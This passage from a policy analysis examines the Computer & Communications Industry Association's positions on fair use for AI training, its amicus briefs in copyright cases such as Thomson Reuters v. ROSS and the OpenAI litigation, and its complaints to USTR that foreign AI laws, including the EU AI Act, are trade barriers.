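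CCIA's May 2026 policy paper, *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence*, mentions neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the TRAIN Act. In it, CCIA asks the government to oppose any measure that would narrow fair use or "impose de facto licensing requirements", which would cover the Hawley–Blumenthal consent rule. The TRAIN Act conflicts with CCIA's 2023 position on disclosure. CCIA told the Copyright Office that it considered existing law sufficient, but that it could see some use for one new law, an exception specifically for AI training without payment.

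The paper is more favourable to licensing than CCIA's earlier filings. In 2023 CCIA called direct licensing infeasible in most, if not all, creative sectors, at least if developers needed permission in advance. CCIA now encourages voluntary agreements, as long as the law doesn't require them for training.

CCIA points to four foreign legal systems as models. Japan and Singapore have exceptions that cover AI training without payment. Israel's justice ministry has issued an opinion that its fair use law, which follows the American one, generally permits training. The EU allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, for scientific research, and for other purposes unless the copyright owner opts out. Because opt-outs have legal force there, the EU is an awkward model for CCIA, which has argued that an American opt-out should have no bearing on fair use. The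 paper does accept "voluntary safeguards" such as rights reservations. It recommends that American negotiators write exceptions like the foreign ones into trade agreements, and CCIA reports stricter foreign copyright rules to USTR as barriers.

The White House already agreed with much of this. Its March 2026 legislative framework left the dispute to the courts but, according to CCIA's summary, said that training on copyrighted material does not inherently violate copyright law. CCIA wanted the administration to go further and support developers in court. On 1 September the Department of Justice did so in the OpenAI litigation by filing the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026).

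Law firm Lowenstein Sandler's summary, *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, explains that the department urged courts to judge internal training separately from public outputs. Matthew Sag, a law professor whose work CCIA has cited since 2020, notes that the department also rejected the market dilution theory. CCIA had requested this kind of filing four months earlier, but it probably deserves little of the credit, since the administration had already taken its side in March.

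### The court briefs

In July 2025 CCIA (2025) joined a Chamber of Progress brief in *Doe v. GitHub*, before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The case concerns a ban on removing copyright notices and authors' names from works, not fair use. CCIA filed its first brief on fair use and AI training that September, in a case about legal research.

ROSS Intelligence trained a search engine for court opinions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first held that the fair use question had to go to trial. Bibas (2025), in *Memorandum Opinion*, changed his mind and ruled for Thomson Reuters. He found that the second and third fair use factors favoured ROSS but the first and fourth outweighed them.

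In its *Brief Amici Curiae of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025), filed with Chamber of Progress and NetChoice, CCIA asked the Third Circuit Court of Appeals to reverse Bibas's ruling. It argued that Bibas should have considered what ROSS did with the 2,243 headnotes at issue instead of comparing ROSS's search engine with Westlaw as a whole. The headnotes never appeared in ROSS's product, which showed users only judicial opinions. CCIA contrasted this with *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court found fair use even though Google had put 11,500 lines of copied code into its phone software. On the fourth factor, CCIA argued that a search engine doesn't substitute for headnotes and that competing with Westlaw is legitimate.

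CCIA also asked the judges not to extend their reasoning to generative AI. It wanted the court to say plainly if the direct competition between the two companies mattered to the outcome, because many AI cases do not involve direct competitors.

According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, ROSS conceded at oral argument that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, and struggled to explain why that did not defeat fair use.

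The Third Circuit ruled against ROSS on 29 September 2026. CCIA (2025) had said that all four factors clearly supported fair use, so the court must have disagreed about at least one. CCIA did better on its other request, as The Rio Times reports that the judges distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. That leaves open whether training generative AI is fair use, which matters most to CCIA's members. The decision doesn't bind courts in California or New York, where the main generative AI cases are. Rights holders there can still cite it as an appellate ruling that training an AI system on copyrighted text was not fair use, whereas the two California rulings come from trial courts.

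In the lyrics case, the publishers say that Claude competes with songwriters, and they point to a song made with it that drew tens of thousands of views on YouTube. CCIA answers that the song is new expression and that treating it as a harm would raise First Amendment problems. It asked Judge Eumi Lee to follow both California rulings on transformative use, but only Alsup's on market harm.

CCIA (2026) made the same argument in August, again with NetChoice and A.I. Progress, in *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, another northern California lawsuit. Judge Charles Breyer scheduled a hearing in the lawsuit for 30 October.

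The largest case, in New York, combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by the New York Times, the Authors Guild and others. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Stein had not ruled by late November.

In CCIA's *AI and Copyrights* (2026), Kappler summarises the brief that CCIA filed with other groups. He accepts that OpenAI used the plaintiffs' works without permission, so the defence depends on fair use. The first two arguments, on the purpose of copyright and on transformative use, match those in the lyrics case. In the third, the groups now dispute the plaintiffs' claim for lost licensing fees as well as market dilution.

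Some writers side with CCIA on dilution. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) describes a brief in which the Authors Alliance argues that authors also need fair use because they build on earlier works. The group warns that a rule made for AI would extend beyond AI.

In its brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) disputes nearly every step of CCIA's argument. It says that training is not transformative, and that a transformative purpose would not by itself establish fair use. It argues that the Google Books and search engine cases differ from AI training, that OpenAI is wrong to rely on the two California rulings, and that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use.

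The Alliance's argument about licensing may be the most damaging to CCIA in this court. The Alliance says that robust markets for training licences already exist, and it cites *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 decision of the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind Stein. The court counted publishers' lost licensing fees against Texaco, which had photocopied journal articles, because there was a workable way to buy licences. CCIA's 2020 comments relied on a later Second Circuit decision, *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust*, which held that lost licensing revenue counts only when the use substitutes for the original. If Stein finds *Texaco* the closer fit, the voluntary deals that CCIA now encourages will help the plaintiffs show that a market exists.

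## The case against foreign AI laws as trade barriers

A fair use victory in American courts would protect CCIA's members only in the United States. A developer that sells its models in Europe, South Korea or India must also follow the rules there. CCIA therefore asks American trade officials to press other governments to change those rules.

### How a complaint becomes a trade dispute

A dispute often begins when a company finds a foreign rule costly and tells its trade association. Every autumn, USTR invites such complaints for its National Trade Estimate, the annual report on foreign trade barriers. In September, USTR (2025) asked for comments on "significant foreign barriers to, or distortions of, U.S. exports" by 30 October. CCIA (2025) called these filings "one of the primary bases" on which USTR decides what to list. USTR publishes the report in the spring and uses it to set priorities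 for negotiation and enforcement.

A listing imposes no tariff, does not commit the government to act, and is not a finding that the foreign law breaks a trade agreement. In its response to the 2024 report, CCIA accepted that many such measures "may fall outside the scope of trade rules". It described the NTE as groundwork for a later review and a signal to foreign governments about which laws concern the United States. Public Citizen's *Comments to the United States Trade Representative* (2025) objects to the NTE largely because of this signal. The group calls the report "a value judgment" about American priorities and opposes listing public-interest laws such as the EU AI Act.

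After a law is listed, USTR can raise it in trade talks, or the president can threaten tariffs. USTR can also open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section allows tariffs against a foreign practice that is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, even if the practice breaks no agreement.

In Brazil's case, USTR found several intellectual property practices actionable and took action in July 2026, according to C4IP's *Comments Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers to U.S. Exports for 2027 Reporting* (2026). C4IP, a coalition that campaigns for stronger patents and copyrights, then asked USTR to include those findings in the next NTE. NTE filings can also become evidence in Section 301 cases. One case file includes the Consumer Technology Association's October 2025 submission (2025) as an exhibit.

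### What CCIA reports to USTR

CCIA's October 2025 filing listed 516 barriers in 61 countries. A year later, CCIA (2026) counted 778 in 76 countries. Some of the increase comes from covering more countries, but the average per country also rose, from about eight to ten. The 516 included proposed measures, so a bill that never passes could count as much as a law in force.

American exports of digitally deliverable services grew by 11% between 2024 and 2025, to $813.4 billion. Jonathan McHale, CCIA's vice president for digital trade, says foreign restrictions have held back growth. That may be true, but counting the restrictions doesn't measure their effect on growth.

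AI is one category among many in these filings. CCIA's 2025 announcement complained generally about obstacles to AI development, and its 2026 announcement also objected to copyright amendments that "constrain AI training efforts by U.S. suppliers". Neither announcement names the EU AI Act. CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025), a summary published with that year's filing, begins its list of European trends with the Digital Markets Act, which regulates large online platforms.

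CCIA was more specific about AI in December 2025, when it commented on the American AI Exports Program, a Commerce Department effort to promote sales of American AI abroad. CCIA (2025) objected to forced disclosure of source code, algorithms, model weights or training data, and to "imbalanced copyright obligations". It also objected to requirements based on how much computing power a developer used to train a model, calling such thresholds "inaccurate proxies".

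The EU AI Act contains rules of each kind, although its disclosure duties are milder than one might expect from CCIA's list. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must then test the model and report serious incidents. Developers don't have to publish their weights or source code, but the European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it.

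CCIA has sometimes, but not always, claimed that such rules discriminate. In October 2024, it told USTR that thresholds in EU digital laws "appear to specifically target U.S. suppliers" (CCIA, 2024). It also complained that the US–EU Trade and Technology Council, an intergovernmental forum, had avoided discussing the AI Act. In its December 2025 comments, CCIA said only that compute thresholds are inaccurate and can impede the supply of AI services across borders, which a badly designed threshold can do without favouring anyone.

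In January 2026, CCIA complained of South Korea's "discriminatory computational thresholds" in comments for Special 301, USTR's annual review of foreign intellectual property rules. Korea's AI law took effect that month. CCIA had filed views in October on the law's enforcement decree, which places safety duties on models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The number itself hardly seems discriminatory, since the proposed FRONTIER Act in the United States uses the same figure and might apply to the same companies. CCIA could still argue that the threshold discriminates in effect if almost no Korean developer trains models that large.

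In its January comments, CCIA also attacked "'hybrid' copyright levies in India". An Indian government working paper had proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed but requiring them to pay royalties once they sold the resulting AI. CCIA wrote that policy debates had "crystallized into enacted statutes", but the Indian plan was still a proposal. CCIA (2026) said the comments included a new section on restrictive AI rules and licensing mandates in Brazil, India and the EU.

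Special 301 is an unusual place for this complaint. Congress created the review mainly to identify countries that protect intellectual property too weakly, and CCIA uses it against countries it thinks give copyright owners too much protection. CCIA relies on a clause about "fair and equitable market access" for Americans who depend on intellectual property. The 1988 conference report that CCIA quotes gives examples of barriers to that access, such as requiring government approval to distribute a product or refusing to let a company open an office. Those examples concern the sale of protected works. A fee for copying other people's works to build a product does not closely resemble them, although the conference report says its list is not exhaustive. CCIA did not ask USTR to put any particular country on its watch lists.

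### What USTR listed

According to CCIA, USTR had identified the EU AI Act as a trade barrier before 2024. The 2024 NTE dropped or sharply cut back several entries, including those on the AI Act, the DMA, and Australian and Canadian laws that make platforms pay for news. USTR, then led by Katherine Tai under President Biden, held that governments have a right to regulate in the public interest.

Schruers accused USTR of abandoning American trade interests. McHale argued that its first job was to identify significant restrictions, and that foreign governments could defend them afterwards. That argument is less persuasive because CCIA also values the NTE as a signal to foreign governments, and USTR sends that signal before any review has decided whether a listed law is justified. SIIA, a software industry group, joined 11 other organisations in urging Congress to make USTR reverse the change.

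The trade groups were happier with the 2025 NTE, the first of President Trump's second term. NetChoice said it "squarely addresses" the DMA and the AI Act. CCIA (2025) welcomed the "reinstatement of several barriers" but did not name the AI Act.

In March 2026, CCIA (2026) praised the next report and listed the kinds of barrier it covered. The list ranged from digital taxes to payments for news but did not include AI regulation. USTR (2026) emphasised other countries' commitments in new trade agreements.

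According to Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, USTR used a new section of its 2026 report to complain that American companies were excluded from South Korean programmes for buying AI infrastructure, citing a May 2025 tender for graphics processors. Excluding foreign bidders is much more clearly discriminatory than setting a compute threshold, but it concerns government purchasing and has little to do with AI safety or copyright rules.

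The table compares the three reports, as the trade groups and Asia Business Daily describe them.

| Measure | 2024 NTE | 2025 NTE | 2026 NTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Dropped or cut back | Included | Not in CCIA's summary |
| Platform rules such as the DMA | DMA dropped or cut back | Included | Included |
| Data localisation | Indonesian and Vietnamese rules dropped or cut back | Included | Included |
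| Payments for news | Australian and Canadian laws dropped or cut back | Included | Included |
| Digital services taxes | Included | Included | Included |
| Korean AI procurement | No separate section | No separate section | New section |

CCIA's older complaints, about taxes, data and platforms, have fared better than its complaints about AI law.

### Tariff threats and the agreement with the EU

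The Trump administration also let CCIA raise complaints outside the annual report. In early 2025, as it prepared new tariffs, the administration asked for examples of unfair and non-reciprocal trade practices. CCIA (2025) estimated in its March response that EU digital rules cost a large American technology company an average of $430 million a year, or $2.2 billion for the five largest together. CCIA estimated that lawsuits and inadvertent violations could cost each company another $4.3 billion to $12.5 billion a year.

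These figures cover EU digital regulation in general, so they don't isolate the cost of the AI Act. The exposure estimate also looks high. In *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the law firm Steptoe counts €3.65 billion in EU fines across three platform services in 2025, a total close to CCIA's lowest figure for a single company.

Tariff pressure can change foreign law. In October 2025 CCIA credited the administration with getting Canada, India, Pakistan and New Zealand to drop enacted or proposed digital services taxes. It named no AI law that a government had withdrawn under such pressure.

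In a framework agreement reached in August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*. The paper also quotes Trump's charge that digital taxes and rules are "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". The EU promised not to adopt network usage fees, which would make online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic, but it made no promise about the AI Act.

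By November, CCIA (2025) was asking for "concrete steps" before American officials visited Brussels, and it listed discriminatory application of the DMA as its first complaint. CCIA's *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025) also says the Commission had opened new DMA investigations "solely against U.S. companies". Steptoe identifies the DMA and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content, as Washington's main concerns. The AI Act seems to have been a secondary issue for both CCIA and the administration.

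CCIA was more conciliatory in its comments on the AI Exports Program. It told the Commerce Department to treat the EU as a priority market and praised the "high levels of regulatory transparency" among such partners. It also said trade barriers "should not automatically disqualify markets" from the programme. CCIA has a commercial reason for this position, because its members would lose government help in some of their largest markets if strict regulation disqualified a country.

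The comments also suggest mutual recognition, a remedy that would leave foreign laws in place. One country would accept tests carried out in another, so a developer wouldn't need to repeat them in every market. That would reduce the cost of complying with different national rules, but it wouldn't help a company that objects to the testing requirement itself.

CCIA also warned that some American export controls, such as requirements for remote "kill switches" or for chips that continuously report their location, could drive customers to other suppliers.

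### Whether the AI Act discriminates

The EU replies that the AI Act applies to every supplier in its market, wherever the company is based. In *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, Nagrath (2026) agrees that the law applies to all suppliers but argues that the burden falls disproportionately on American companies because they are the leading suppliers of AI to Europe.

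Foreign AI laws probably do affect American companies most, but so would almost any AI rule while those companies lead the market. CCIA told the Commerce Department that the United States controls about 74% of the world's high-end AI supercomputing capacity. With a share that large, even a threshold chosen only for safety would apply mainly to American models.

The EU's reply doesn't settle the matter either, because under World Trade Organization rules on services, identical treatment can still count as discrimination if it shifts competition in favour of domestic suppliers. CCIA could argue that European developers benefit because their smaller models stay below the threshold. But the French company Mistral has the same basic duties for its general-purpose models as Google does, and much less money to meet them. CCIA would need evidence that the Act has helped European developers win business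 from American ones, which its estimates of compliance costs do not provide.

The DMA is easier to challenge as a trade barrier because the Commission designates individual companies under it, and most of them are American. The International Center for Law & Economics makes its World Trade Organization argument about a different measure, a draft EU cybersecurity scheme that would require suppliers to have a local presence. The center asks USTR to list the AI Act as well, but advises against retaliatory tariffs.

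CCIA also opposes some similar rules in the United States, including California's SB 53. This suggests that much of its objection is to the regulation itself and would remain even if the EU treated every company identically. Opposing such rules in both places is consistent, but it weakens the claim that the foreign rules are a trade problem.

None of this would necessarily stop the administration from acting, because a practice can be "unreasonable" under Section 301 without being discriminatory. *Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath 2026) asked USTR in October to investigate the EU under that section.

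### The EU's amendments

The EU has since delayed parts of the AI Act. In November 2025, three months after the framework agreement, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EU negotiators later agreed on a text that simplified the Act and delayed compliance deadlines, though CCIA thought they had missed opportunities to do more. The Council, which represents the member states, gave the text final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

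There is little evidence of American influence, though the timing makes it plausible. The Commission had a practical reason to wait, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. In July 2025, before the framework agreement, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a two-year pause.

The content of the Commission's proposal also counts against American pressure as the main cause. The proposal left the duties on general-purpose models mostly unchanged, including the training-data summaries and the compute threshold. Those parts of the Act are closest to CCIA's trade complaints, so one might expect a concession to Washington to start there.

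CCIA also opposes the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act. The European Commission introduced the proposal on 3 June 2026 as part of a "tech sovereignty" package meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. CCIA published *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (2026) the same day.
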